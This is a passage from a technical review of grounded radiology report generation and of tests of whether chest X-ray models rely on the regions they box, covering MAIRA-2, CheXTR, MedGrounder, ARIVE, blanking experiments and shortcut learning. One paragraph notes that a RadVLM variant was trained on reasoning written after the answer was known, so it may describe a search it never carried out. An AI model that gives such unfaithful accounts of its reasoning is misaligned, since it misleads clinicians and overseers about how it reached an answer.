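Dividing MAIRA-2's spatial precision by its grounding precision gives the share of its boxed sentences that the radiologist's report supported, about 49% on GR-Bench and 46% on PadChest-GR. Both shares are below the logical precision for all sentences, by more than 20 points on GR-Bench. The unboxed sentences, many of them routine negatives, raise the logical score.

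On GR-Bench, recall above 90% with precision of 69% suggests that many boxes were too large, since a large box easily covers the radiologist's box but also includes many pixels outside it. On PadChest-GR, precision and recall were about equal. Bannur and colleagues suggest that text scores were lower on PadChest-GR partly because its Spanish reports are shorter and don't include the reason for the examination.

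### CheXTR: the finding and its place together

MAIRA-2 learns to write the findings in the order the radiologist used. If the radiologist mentions the heart before an effusion, training penalises a correct report that starts with the effusion. CheXTR, which Seibold and colleagues described in November 2026, treats the findings as an unordered set.

The network has a fixed number of queries. A query is a list of numbers, learned in training, that the network uses to collect information from the patches of the image. Each query produces:

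- the probability that it holds a finding at all
- a probability for each of 5,264 finding names
- whether the finding is present, how certain it is and how severe
- a probability for each of 187 anatomical regions
- a mask, which scores every patch of the image.

The training targets come from MIMIC-CXR reports. For example, a language model turns "small bilateral pleural effusions" into a name (pleural effusion), attributes (present, definite and mild) and regions (the bases of the left and right lungs). The target mask covers those regions, so no one has to draw a box. Masks for tubes and other devices come from a separate detector instead. About 24% of device findings have no mask because the detector found no acceptable match.

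During training, the software has to decide which query should answer for which finding. It calculates a cost for every pair of query i and finding f:

cost(i, f) = −log gᵢ − log pᵢ(name of f) + w · (location error)

Here gᵢ is the query's probability of holding a finding, pᵢ is the probability it assigns to the right name, and w is the weight on location. Hungarian matching then finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost.

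This example uses a report with an effusion and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), and omits the location term. Query A has g = 0.9 and gives effusion a probability of 0.8 and cardiomegaly 0.1. Query B has g = 0.7 and gives effusion 0.6 and cardiomegaly 0.3.

| | Effusion | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|
| Query A | 0.33 | 2.41 |
| Query B | 0.87 | 1.56 |

Assigning A to the effusion and B to the heart has a lower matching cost (1.89) than the reverse (3.28). Training therefore pushes B toward cardiomegaly, although its top prediction was effusion, so the two queries stop duplicating each other. Unmatched queries are all pushed toward "no finding".

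Some duplicates remain, so a small network called the resolver merges queries that describe the same finding, including those from a side view. When a language model rather than a template writes the report, it cites the finding behind each sentence, and 99.7% of the predicted findings appeared in a cited line. Each sentence can be traced to a region because the region is part of the prediction that produced the sentence.

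Seibold and colleagues compared the regions with radiologists' boxes on 164 test images from MS-CXR and 949 from VinDr-CXR. "Named" is the share of boxed findings that the report mentions. "Centre" is the share of named findings whose region contains the centre of the radiologist's box. "Overlap" is the share of all boxed findings that the report names and whose region has an IoU above a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.95. CheXagent-2 and CheXOne don't write boxes in their reports, so the team used each model's phrase-locating mode for every sentence.

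| System | Named, MS-CXR | Centre, MS-CXR | Overlap, MS-CXR | Named, VinDr-CXR | Centre, VinDr-CXR | Overlap, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXTR | 0.798 | 1.000 | 0.528 | 0.387 | 0.963 | 0.126 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.713 | 0.910 | 0.454 | 0.312 | 0.865 | 0.098 |
| RGRG | 0.745 | 0.886 | 0.406 | 0.257 | 0.768 | 0.103 |
| ChEX | 0.798 | 0.853 | 0.386 | 0.243 | 0.709 | 0.096 |
| CheXOne | 0.660 | 0.944 | 0.368 | 0.315 | 0.793 | 0.107 |
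| CheXagent-2 | 0.670 | 0.762 | 0.284 | 0.282 | 0.795 | 0.124 |
| Usual location, with the findings given | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.478 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.235 |

CheXTR had the best result among the report generators in every column, tied with ChEX in one. Part of its lead in overlap comes from naming more findings. Dividing overlap by the share of findings named gives a rough score for the named findings alone. On MS-CXR, this score is 0.66 for CheXTR and 0.64 for MAIRA-2. On VinDr-CXR, it is 0.33 for CheXTR, 0.40 for RGRG and 0.44 for CheXagent-2. However, a system that names fewer findings may be naming the easier ones.

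The near-perfect centre scores are also partly due to the size of the regions, since a region covering the whole base of a lung contains the centre of most effusions there. Seibold and colleagues say that the masks show anatomical regions, not the precise borders of a lesion.

The last row scores a fixed-box program, which is given the correct list of findings and puts each one in its usual place. Most tables of ChestX-ray8 results lack this check. The program beats every system except CheXTR on MS-CXR, and every system on VinDr-CXR. Much of its advantage comes from having the list, because the other systems must also detect the findings. However, its MS-CXR score suggests that a lot of the overlap there comes from the usual anatomical location of each finding.

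### MedGrounder: boxes for a finished report

Boxes can also be added after the report is written, without changing the report generator. This requires a phrase-grounding model, which takes an image and a phrase and returns the matching region. Older phrase-grounding models always return exactly one box, so they draw a box for "No pneumothorax" and only one for effusions on both sides. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) introduces MedGrounder, which can return no boxes, one or several.

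MedGrounder encodes the image and the phrase separately and then combines them. Five queries each produce a box and a confidence score. As in CheXTR, training matches the queries one-to-one with the reference boxes, but here it does so by comparing box coordinates. When a phrase has no box, training pushes all five queries toward low confidence. In use, the software keeps boxes with a confidence above 0.8 and merges those that overlap.

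The few thousand phrases with radiologists' boxes were not enough to train the model, so the team first trained it on the automatic sentence–region pairs in Chest ImaGenome. One sentence there, "There is no pleural effusion, pneumothorax, or pulmonary edema", has six boxes. The team deleted the boxes for normal and negative sentences and had a language model remove redundant regions, such as the whole left lung when the left lower zone was also listed. This cut the number of boxes by 82%, from 2.4 million to 427,000. A model trained on the original pairs put a box on every phrase in PadChest-GR that should have none, while a model trained on the cleaned pairs correctly left 86.5% of those phrases without a box.

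Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned MedGrounder on radiologists' boxes. The table shows the share of PadChest-GR test phrases with a fully correct answer. For phrases with boxes, an answer is correct only if each predicted box matches a reference box at an IoU of at least 0.5, with none missing and none extra.

| System | No box expected (874 phrases) | One box (983) | Several boxes (255) |
|---|---|---|---|
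| MedGrounder | 89.7% | 47.6% | 24.5% |
| MAIRA-2, grounded-report mode | 91.0% | 45.8% | 14.9% |
| TransVG, which always returns one box | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |

TransVG is better at placing a single box because it doesn't have to predict how many to draw. MedGrounder improves most clearly on MAIRA-2 for phrases with several boxes, and it used about a tenth as many human-annotated phrases.

To make a grounded report, the software splits a finished report into sentences and runs each one through MedGrounder with the image. Zhang and colleagues had MAIRA-2 write reports without boxes for the 915 PadChest-GR test images, added MedGrounder's boxes, and compared the results with MAIRA-2's own grounded reports. They scored both with F1, which combines RadFact's precision and recall.

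| System | Logical F1 | Grounding F1 | Spatial F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 alone | 53.9 | 77.6 | 27.9 |
| MAIRA-2 text with MedGrounder boxes | 53.7 | 75.4 | 28.2 |

The two are nearly equal. If the 37% spatial precision that Bannur and colleagues measured also holds for this run of MAIRA-2, a spatial F1 of 27.9 implies a spatial recall of about 22%. MAIRA-2 would then have missed or misplaced roughly four in five of the findings that radiologists boxed.

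MedGrounder paired with a smaller report generator, CXRMate-RRG24, was 5.5 times as fast as MAIRA-2. On the 38 test cases that this generator had not trained on, the pair had a grounding F1 of 97 but a spatial F1 of only 42, against 52 for MAIRA-2. Wrong sentences lower spatial F1 even when the boxes are good. MedGrounder's training phrases all come from radiologists' reports on the same image, so its training included almost no false findings that should get no box.

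MedGrounder also shows how much a score depends on the conventions for drawing boxes. Adding PadChest-GR to the training data improved results on PadChest-GR but worsened them on MS-CXR. For pleural effusion, the share of fully correct MS-CXR phrases fell from 50% to 14%, probably from seven phrases to two. Effusion box centres differ between the two datasets by an average of about 9% of the image width. For cardiomegaly, where the two datasets have closely similar boxes, accuracy stayed at 100%.

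### Rewarding overlap with reinforcement learning

Ordinary training treats coordinates as words. If the correct left edge is at step 56, a model that puts its probability on 57 gets the same penalty as one that puts it on 12, although 57 is almost correct. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, software scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to RadVLM, a chest X-ray model with eight billion parameters. The model writes eight answers for each image and instruction. The software matches predicted boxes one-to-one with reference boxes and gives each pair credit in proportion to its IoU. Missing and extra boxes lower the score. Raising a box's IoU from 0.30 to 0.45 therefore increases the reward,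 even though both values fall below a threshold of 0.5.

Training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With four answers that have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.22. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely.

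The table gives mean average precision, a combined measure of precision and recall that counts a box as correct when its IoU is above 0.5. In all four tests, the model is told what to locate. Qwen3-VL is the general-purpose model that RadVLM started from.

| Model | Anatomical regions (Chest ImaGenome) | Abnormalities (VinDr-CXR) | Phrases (MS-CXR) | Phrases (PadChest-GR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.1 | 5.1 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
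| Qwen3-VL with reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 36.0 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
| RadVLM | 82.1 | 44.2 | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| RadVLM with reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 45.9 | 87.9 | 63.0 |
| MAIRA-2 | 19.8 | 11.3 | 80.1 | 38.8 |

Reinforcement learning brought the general model close to RadVLM, which had trained on more than a million chest X-ray examples. It improved RadVLM itself by about two to four points. A version that wrote out its reasoning before answering did no better overall. MAIRA-2's low scores in the first two columns are a poor measure of its quality, since its training didn't include boxes for named regions or for the VinDr-CXR labels.

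Gundersen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning separately for boxes and for report text, so the best boxes and the best reports come from different versions. Neither result is a score for a grounded report.

### ARIVE: the region before the reasoning

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, a system that boxes each anatomical region before commenting on it. ARIVE starts with the whole X-ray and writes the coordinates of a region, such as the heart. Software crops that region, a second image encoder processes the crop, and the resulting features are added to the model's input, where they are available for everything ARIVE writes afterwards. ARIVE then comments on the region and either chooses another or stops. Once it stops, it writes the report.

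No one had recorded radiologists working this way on MIMIC-CXR, so Huang and colleagues generated the examples. A language model rewrote each report as step-by-step reasoning, following a standard reading order from tubes and airway to bones, then inserted Chest ImaGenome boxes at the steps where the report mentioned a significant finding in one of the 29 regions. The 159,416 examples average 400 words of reasoning and nearly six boxes each. They caution that these texts do not faithfully record how radiologists think.

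The team then used reinforcement learning with four rewards for the boxes, the findings in the reasoning, the findings in the final report, and the medical terms and relations in the report. Rare regions and findings counted for more. They later removed parts of the training to measure their effect. The table gives results on 142 X-rays with abnormal findings and doctor-checked Chest ImaGenome boxes. Region F1 measures whether the system picked the right regions, and report F1 covers 14 findings.

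| Training | Region F1 | Mean IoU | Report F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text only | 0.579 | 0.430 | 0.455 |
| Reasoning with crops | 0.605 | 0.474 | 0.472 |
| Crops and all four rewards (ARIVE) | 0.603 | 0.474 | 0.505 |
| ARIVE without the box reward | 0.591 | 0.455 | 0.492 |
| ARIVE without the final-report reward for findings | 0.618 | 0.493 | 0.463 |

Feeding the crops back in and adding the box reward each improved both the boxes and the report. But the version with the best boxes had nearly the worst report, which suggests that box accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how accurate the text is. With 142 images, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

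Like RGRG, ARIVE draws boxes around anatomy, and it is much better at choosing common regions than rare ones. On a larger set of 636 X-rays, its F1 for selecting the right upper lung zone was 0.226, up from 0.083 before reinforcement learning. The upper and middle zones and the tops of the lungs make up only about 2.8% of the boxes in its training data, but many pneumothoraces occur there. A radiologist graded the locations in 100 examples from 1 to 5 and gave 81 of them a 4 or 5. The lower grades were partly due to crops that cut off some of the left lung or the heart.

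### Which current scores are comparable?

No published test covers all of these systems. Only systems in the same row of this table were tested on the same images with the same measure.

| Test | Systems | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reports, GR-Bench (private), RadFact | MAIRA-2 | Spatial precision 34% |
| Whole reports, PadChest-GR, 915 images, RadFact | MAIRA-2, and its text with MedGrounder's boxes | Spatial F1 of 28, nearly equal |
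| Whole reports, MS-CXR and VinDr-CXR, overlap with radiologists' boxes | CheXTR, MAIRA-2, RGRG, ChEX, CheXOne, CheXagent-2 | CheXTR, 0.528 and 0.126 |
| Given phrases, MS-CXR and PadChest-GR, mean IoU | CURE, MAIRA-2 | CURE, 0.552 and 0.453 |
| Given phrases, the same two datasets, mean average precision | RadVLM, Qwen3-VL, MAIRA-2 | RadVLM with reinforcement learning, 87.9 and 63.0 |
| Anatomical regions, Chest ImaGenome gold set | Versions of ARIVE | Mean IoU of 0.493 on 142 images |

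Scores for locating given phrases can't be compared with scores for whole reports, because the phrase already gives the model a description of what is in the image. These papers report no RadFact scores for CheXTR or ARIVE, so it is unknown whether they have improved on MAIRA-2's spatial precision of 37%. CheXTR's large regions would probably score poorly on RadFact's pixel test.

CURE, which is based on MedGemma, locates and describes regions on instruction. Messina and colleagues report that MAIRA-2, tested on the same phrases as CURE, had a mean IoU of 0.495 on MS-CXR and 0.280 on PadChest-GR. On VinDr-CXR, which CURE had not trained on, CURE scored 0.243 and MAIRA-2 scored 0.161. MedGrounder, fine-tuned on MS-CXR alone, scored 0.558 on the 176 MS-CXR test phrases, about the same as CURE's 0.552, although the two teams may combine multiple boxes differently.

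The gap between CURE and MAIRA-2 may also depend on the instruction MAIRA-2 received. Zhang and colleagues tested both of its box-drawing modes. On PadChest-GR, its regions reached an IoU of at least 0.5 for 38% of the boxed phrases in phrase-grounding mode and 44% in grounded-report mode. On MS-CXR, phrase-grounding mode scored higher, with 51% against 44%. MAIRA-2 was trained on PadChest-GR in one mode and on MS-CXR in the other, so a comparison that uses a single mode for both datasets understates one of the results.

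### General medical and frontier models

General-purpose models and medical models that cover many kinds of image are still poor at placing boxes on chest X-rays unless they are specially trained to do so. *RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with boxes from four sources, including PadChest-GR, VinDr-CXR and MS-CXR. Each model was given the name of a disease or region and had to return its box. The mean IoU was 0.17 for Qwen3-VL and 0.22 for InternVL-3.5, both general-purpose models. The medical models Lingshu, HuluMed and MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.22, 0.17 and 0.15.

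RadSight, the team's own model, scored 0.35. It was trained on several million examples, including boxes from the same four sources, so part of its lead may come from having learned how the radiologists in these datasets draw boxes. The benchmark's task, drawing a box for a named finding, is also easier than writing a grounded report.

Large general models do better on text. Huang and colleagues had a radiologist grade reports on 100 cases without knowing each report's source. Qwen3.5, an open general model with 397 billion parameters, averaged 3.51 out of 5 and ARIVE 3.47, compared with 3.88 for the original reports. But the study didn't measure the accuracy of any boxes from Qwen3.5.

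None of these comparisons includes boxes from the closed frontier models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Seibold and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only to extract findings from the text of the test reports.

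## Does a correct box show what the prediction depended on?

The overlap scores for CheXTR, MAIRA-2 and the other systems measure whether a box is in the right place, but not whether the output depended on that place, which is the third claim a reader may take from a box. The design of a network can settle part of this question. The rest requires experiments that change the image or the network and record what happens to the output.

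### How much of the image feeds one position of a heatmap?

The area of the image that feeds one position of a heatmap, which is much wider than the square beneath it, is the position's receptive field. Its width follows from the network's layers. The field starts at one pixel, and a filter k positions wide adds

(k − 1) × s

pixels to it, where s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions at that stage. For ResNet-50, which TieNet, RGRG and the best 2017 classifier all use, the sum is:

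| Part of the network | Filters | Distance s | Pixels added | Field so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1, 7 wide | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Pooling | 1, 3 wide | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Stage 1 | 3, 3 wide | 4 | 24 | 35 |
| Stage 2 | 4, 3 wide | 8 | 64 | 99 |
| Stage 3 | 6, 3 wide | 16 | 192 | 291 |
| Stage 4 | 3, 3 wide | 32 | 192 | 483 |

Some versions of ResNet-50 halve the resolution one layer later in each of the last three stages, which gives 427 pixels instead of 483.

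A 483-pixel receptive field spans 94% of the width of RGRG's 512-pixel images and 47% of the width of a full-size ChestX-ray8 image. Positions near the edge draw on less of the image, because part of their field falls outside it. By the same calculation, DenseNet-121, the network in many of the heatmap studies, has a receptive field of 2,071 pixels, so every position can draw on the entire X-ray. A standard vision transformer has no such limit, since every patch can exchange information with all the others from the first layer.

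The receptive field is only an upper limit on the area that can influence a feature. Pixels near its centre usually have much more influence than those near its edge, because more paths through the network start from them. A heatmap is therefore often a fair guide to roughly where the evidence is, but a hot spot on the left lung doesn't rule out influence from a marker in the corner of the image.

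### What the designs of RGRG, MAIRA-2 and ARIVE guarantee

RGRG offers a stronger guarantee than a heatmap because GPT-2 writes each sentence from a single region vector, so the image can affect the sentence only through that vector. But the vector can include information from outside the box. For example, if a box around the left lower lung zone spans pixels 300 to 450 across a 512-pixel image, the leftmost feature position under it lies at about pixel 304. A receptive field of 483 pixels centered there reaches left to pixel 63, and one of 427 pixels reaches pixel 91. The vector can therefore contain traces of the heart, the opposite lung and any tube between them. When Tanida and colleagues moved the boxes, the sentences tended to change with them, so the position of the box matters, but the experiment can't show how much the surroundings contribute.

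A correct box from MAIRA-2 or MedGrounder doesn't guarantee that the sentence depended on the boxed region, because both add the box after the sentence. A MAIRA-2 box can still influence later sentences, but MedGrounder is a separate network, so its boxes contain no information about what the report generator used. Yang and colleagues conclude more generally that supplying or predicting a location doesn't guarantee that the image evidence there determines the statement.

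ARIVE reverses the order, boxing a region and processing the crop before it comments. On the 142 X-rays where crops had slightly improved the reports, Huang and colleagues also scored the findings in the reasoning. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate findings, was 0.310 with text-only reasoning and 0.413 with crops. Agreement between the reasoning and the report rose from 0.728 to 0.894. The crops evidently help on average, but it is less clear whether a particular sentence depended on its crop, because the model's input still includes the complete image and all the earlier text.

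A model's written reasoning can't replace a test of what its prediction depended on. Gundersen and colleagues trained one version of RadVLM to describe its search of the image before giving a box. The instructions for producing its training examples supplied the correct answer, then asked for a detailed account of how to locate the evidence, written as if the answer were not yet known. A model trained on such texts can learn to describe a search it never carried out.

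### Tests that change the image or the network

Four tests bear on dependence:

| Change | Result if the output depends on the box | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the inside of the box | The output changes, and more than it does after blanking an equal area elsewhere | Whether the finding mattered or something else in the box, such as the tip of a tube |
| Blank everything outside the box | The output stays the same | Whether the model would also have reached it from evidence outside the box |
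| Move the box, in systems that accept one | The sentence describes the new place | Whether the new sentence is correct |
| Replace the network's trained weights with random numbers | The heatmap changes | Whether the trained network relies on the disease |

The last test checks the method that draws the heatmap, so it can expose a bad method but can't show that a particular heatmap is right.

The first two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose either the air or the chest tube is enough for a classifier to predict a pneumothorax. Blanking the box around the air doesn't change the score, because the tube remains. Blanking everything outside the box doesn't change it either, because the air remains. An engineer who ran only the first test would conclude that the classifier doesn't use the air, and one who ran only the second would miss that it can rely on the tube.

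Blanking also creates unnatural images. Black means air on an X-ray, and a black rectangle adds four sharp edges that an ordinary chest doesn't have, so the network may be responding to the rectangle. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found that responses to unfamiliar images can be arbitrary. They asked yes-or-no questions about findings but replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that normally used the X-ray never answered yes, while a simpler classifier that receives only the image answered yes to 77% of the noise images and 84% of the cat images. A change after blanking may likewise be a default response to a strange image.

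One remedy is to blank an equal area elsewhere as a control. Another is to replace the region with a piece of a different X-ray, so that the result still looks like an X-ray. *RoentMod* instead uses an image generator to add a disease to a normal X-ray. If adding an effusion also raises the score for pneumonia more than the edited image warrants, the classifier is probably treating effusion as a sign of pneumonia. The test depends on the quality of the generated images, so RoentMod's developers first removed any that human readers found unrealistic or that contained unintended disease.

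### Classifying X-rays without the lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blanked out parts of 93,203 frontal X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection from which PadChest-GR comes. They trained DenseNet-121 classifiers for five diseases on complete images and on four kinds of masked image. Two kinds removed the lungs, either along their outline or as a rectangle around them, and the other two kept only the area inside the outline or the rectangle.

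Every kind of classifier did well on test images masked in the same way as its training images, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for effusion. For pneumonia, a disease of the lungs, classifiers trained and tested without the whole lung rectangle still reached 0.74. A model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the margins of the image contained predictive information beyond these three facts.

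Sourget and colleagues then tested the classifiers trained on complete images on masked ones. For all five diseases, these classifiers did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. With the lungs cut out along their outline, the AUC was near or below chance for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia.

The experiment is good evidence that the images contain signs of disease, or of something that accompanies it, outside the lungs, but weaker evidence that the ordinary classifiers did not use the lungs. An effusion collects at the edge of the lung, where the cut may remove it, and the heart lies outside the outline. Two lungs on a black background also look unlike the ordinary training images. Classifiers trained on lung-only images could classify them, so the ordinary classifiers may have failed partly because the images were unfamiliar. Adding a wide margin around the lungs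 brought the AUC back close to its level on complete images, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Which heatmaps depend on the trained network?

The fourth test is the random-weights test, which needs no blanking. XRAI failed it when Arun and colleagues compared heatmap methods. They used a similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, to measure how much each method's maps changed when the weights were randomized.

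Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a combination of the two passed for both pneumonia and pneumothorax. Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two failed for pneumonia. XRAI failed for both.

The team also measured how well heatmaps from a random network located disease. For pneumonia, four of the eight methods did no better with the trained network than with the random one, and two of those four did significantly worse. The random network has learned nothing about pneumonia, so its heatmaps probably follow features of the X-ray itself, such as edges.

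Heatmaps also changed when the team trained the same kind of network twice. For pneumothorax, the average similarity between the two networks' heatmaps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the heatmap method, while two networks trained to outline the air had a similarity of 0.98. The two classifiers may have relied on different evidence, so this doesn't prove the heatmaps were wrong. But a hospital that updated its software could get a different explanation for the same X-ray even if the answer stayed the same.

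Passing the random-weights test shows that heatmaps depend on what a network learned, but a network that learned to recognise a hospital's markers would pass too. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* reports that Grad-CAM maps from three networks changed as the weights were randomised, and takes this as confirmation that the heatmaps give reliable insights, which is more than the test shows.

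### Shortcuts that a box would not show

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking the combined images from these two hospitals by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

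To test whether a network would learn this rule, they built training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, but the rate at each hospital varied from group to group.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
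| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the hospitals it had trained on and, in general, the worse it did elsewhere. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers controlled how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images. Zech and colleagues examined its 7 by 7 grid and found that, on average, 36 of the 49 positions could each identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They concluded that most parts of the image contain signs of its origin. That may be true, but the grid can't establish it. The network was a DenseNet-121 with images only 224 pixels wide, so every position had a receptive field large enough to include the metal marker in the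 corner.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used heatmaps and then ran an experiment. They trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained, with positive and negative X-rays from different sources. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

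DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The marker style more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position. The heatmaps helped identify the markers as something to test, but the evidence that the predictions depended on them came from the swap.

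Chest drains are a harder case, because they accompany pneumothorax at most hospitals. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that a pneumothorax classifier did far worse on patients without a drain than its overall score suggested. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used drains to explain why classifiers detect pneumothorax better in one sex than the other. The difference was significant in images with the natural distribution of drains, but not in images balanced by drain.

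Testing at another hospital may not expose this shortcut. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier that detects tubes could perform well at every hospital and still have little clinical use. DeGrave and colleagues make the same point about patients' sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which networks recognise equally well at new hospitals.

Some shortcuts, such as the sharpness of an image, have no location for a box to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one kind of shortcut. If a network that responds only to sharpness can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, sharpness is a shortcut in that dataset. The method found that sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A classifier that relied on sharpness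 could still have a heatmap that peaked over the lungs.

### Do vision-language models use the image?

A model that doesn't use the image can't have relied on the region it boxes. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a finding was present. They then asked each question again with another patient's X-ray, once with an X-ray for which the correct answer was the same and once with one for which it was the opposite. An ideal system would change none of its correct answers in the first swap and all of them in the second.

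| System | Correct answers that changed, same label | Correct answers that changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The first four systems use the image, since their answers follow the label to some extent. But when the label changes and makes a correct answer wrong, they still give that answer about half the time. Mistral's answers change about as often whether or not the label does, and LLaVA-Med answers yes to everything. The other two systems receive only the question. Errors in the labels, which come from reports, may explain why some answers didn't change. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases agreed with the labels on 86% and 82% of them, compared with 50% to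 73% for the systems.

Accuracy alone hid these differences. On questions based on the MS-CXR boxes, where the finding is always present, a medical language model that received no image answered 91.8% correctly, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B. On questions that need the image, scored so that always giving the same answer gets 50%, the model without the image got 53.0% and Gemma got 63.4%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the radiologist's box and, as controls, an equal area in the corner of the image or at a matching anatomical position. The systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region than when it didn't, so a high confidence score can't replace the blackout test. The study used boxes drawn by radiologists and yes-or-no answers, so its results may not carry over to boxes that a report generator draws for its own sentences.

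*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to generated phrases. The method treats the region linked to a phrase only as candidate evidence and alters that part of the image. It then combines the change in the model's response with a measure of how well the image matches the phrase to estimate the risk that the phrase isn't based on the image. A correct box alone would not give a phrase a low risk.

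For whole reports, the usual test is cruder. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) scores reports on 2,347 studies with the real X-ray and again with a blank image, and uses the drop in quality to measure dependence on the image. In its example, five other models described abnormalities on the blank image, while the paper's own model, CheXLoc, wrote a normal report. A normal report is a sensible default, but the drop also depends on how bad the blank-image report is. A model that describes disease on a blank image has a larger drop than one that writes "The lungs are clear", even if both use real X-rays equally well. The test also can't show whether any one sentence depended on its region.

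### Building the dependence into the network

Instead of testing for dependence afterwards, developers can restrict the network so that its score has to come from known places. *MedicalPatchNet* cuts a 512-pixel X-ray into 64 squares, each 64 pixels wide, and runs the same network on each square separately. The network gives square i a value zᵢ for each disease, positive for evidence in favour and negative for evidence against. The disease score is the plain average, converted to a probability p:

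Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄) / 64

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z))

Suppose four squares along a chest tube each have a value of 48 for pneumothorax, and the other 60 squares each have −1. Then Z = (192 − 60)/64 = 2.06, and the probability is 89%. If the tube squares had also been −1, Z would have been −1 and the probability 27%. A reader can work this out from the map without altering the image, because each square's value depends only on the pixels inside that square.

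This guarantee applies to the plain map of 64 squares. The paper's smoother maps average many passes over shifted copies of the image, so they explain an average of many scores instead of the single score shown.

The cost in accuracy was small. The comparison network, EfficientNetV2-S, has the same architecture but processes the whole image at once.

| Measure | MedicalPatchNet | Whole-image network |
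|---|---|---|
| AUC, ten findings in CheXlocalize | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| AUC, all 14 labels | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity, all 14 labels | 0.763 | 0.798 |
| Specificity, all 14 labels | 0.851 | 0.844 |
| Hottest point inside the radiologists' outline | 0.485 | 0.376 (Grad-CAM) |
| IoU with the outline, correct alarms only | 0.164 | 0.227 (Grad-CAM) |

Pneumonia was the main exception to the similar AUCs, and its AUC improved noticeably with larger squares. Two other designs meant to be interpretable, which compare parts of an image with learned examples, did not produce a usable classifier on the same data.

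The lower IoU doesn't show that the map is a worse explanation. *MedicalPatchNet* describes an imaginary network that detects fractures only from an "R" marker. A method that highlighted random bones would sometimes hit a fracture and so score better than one that correctly highlighted the marker. In a real example from the paper, the whole-image network and MedicalPatchNet both wrongly reported a pneumothorax, and both maps highlighted a chest tube.

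No 64-pixel square contains both edges of the heart, so MedicalPatchNet can't compare the heart's width with the chest's. It still classified cardiomegaly about as well as the whole-image network, so it must use local signs, some of which could be shortcuts. The map shows which square supplied the evidence but not which feature of the square. If a scanner gives all its images a distinctive contrast, the contrast affects every square about equally, and the map can't show whether the prediction depended on it.

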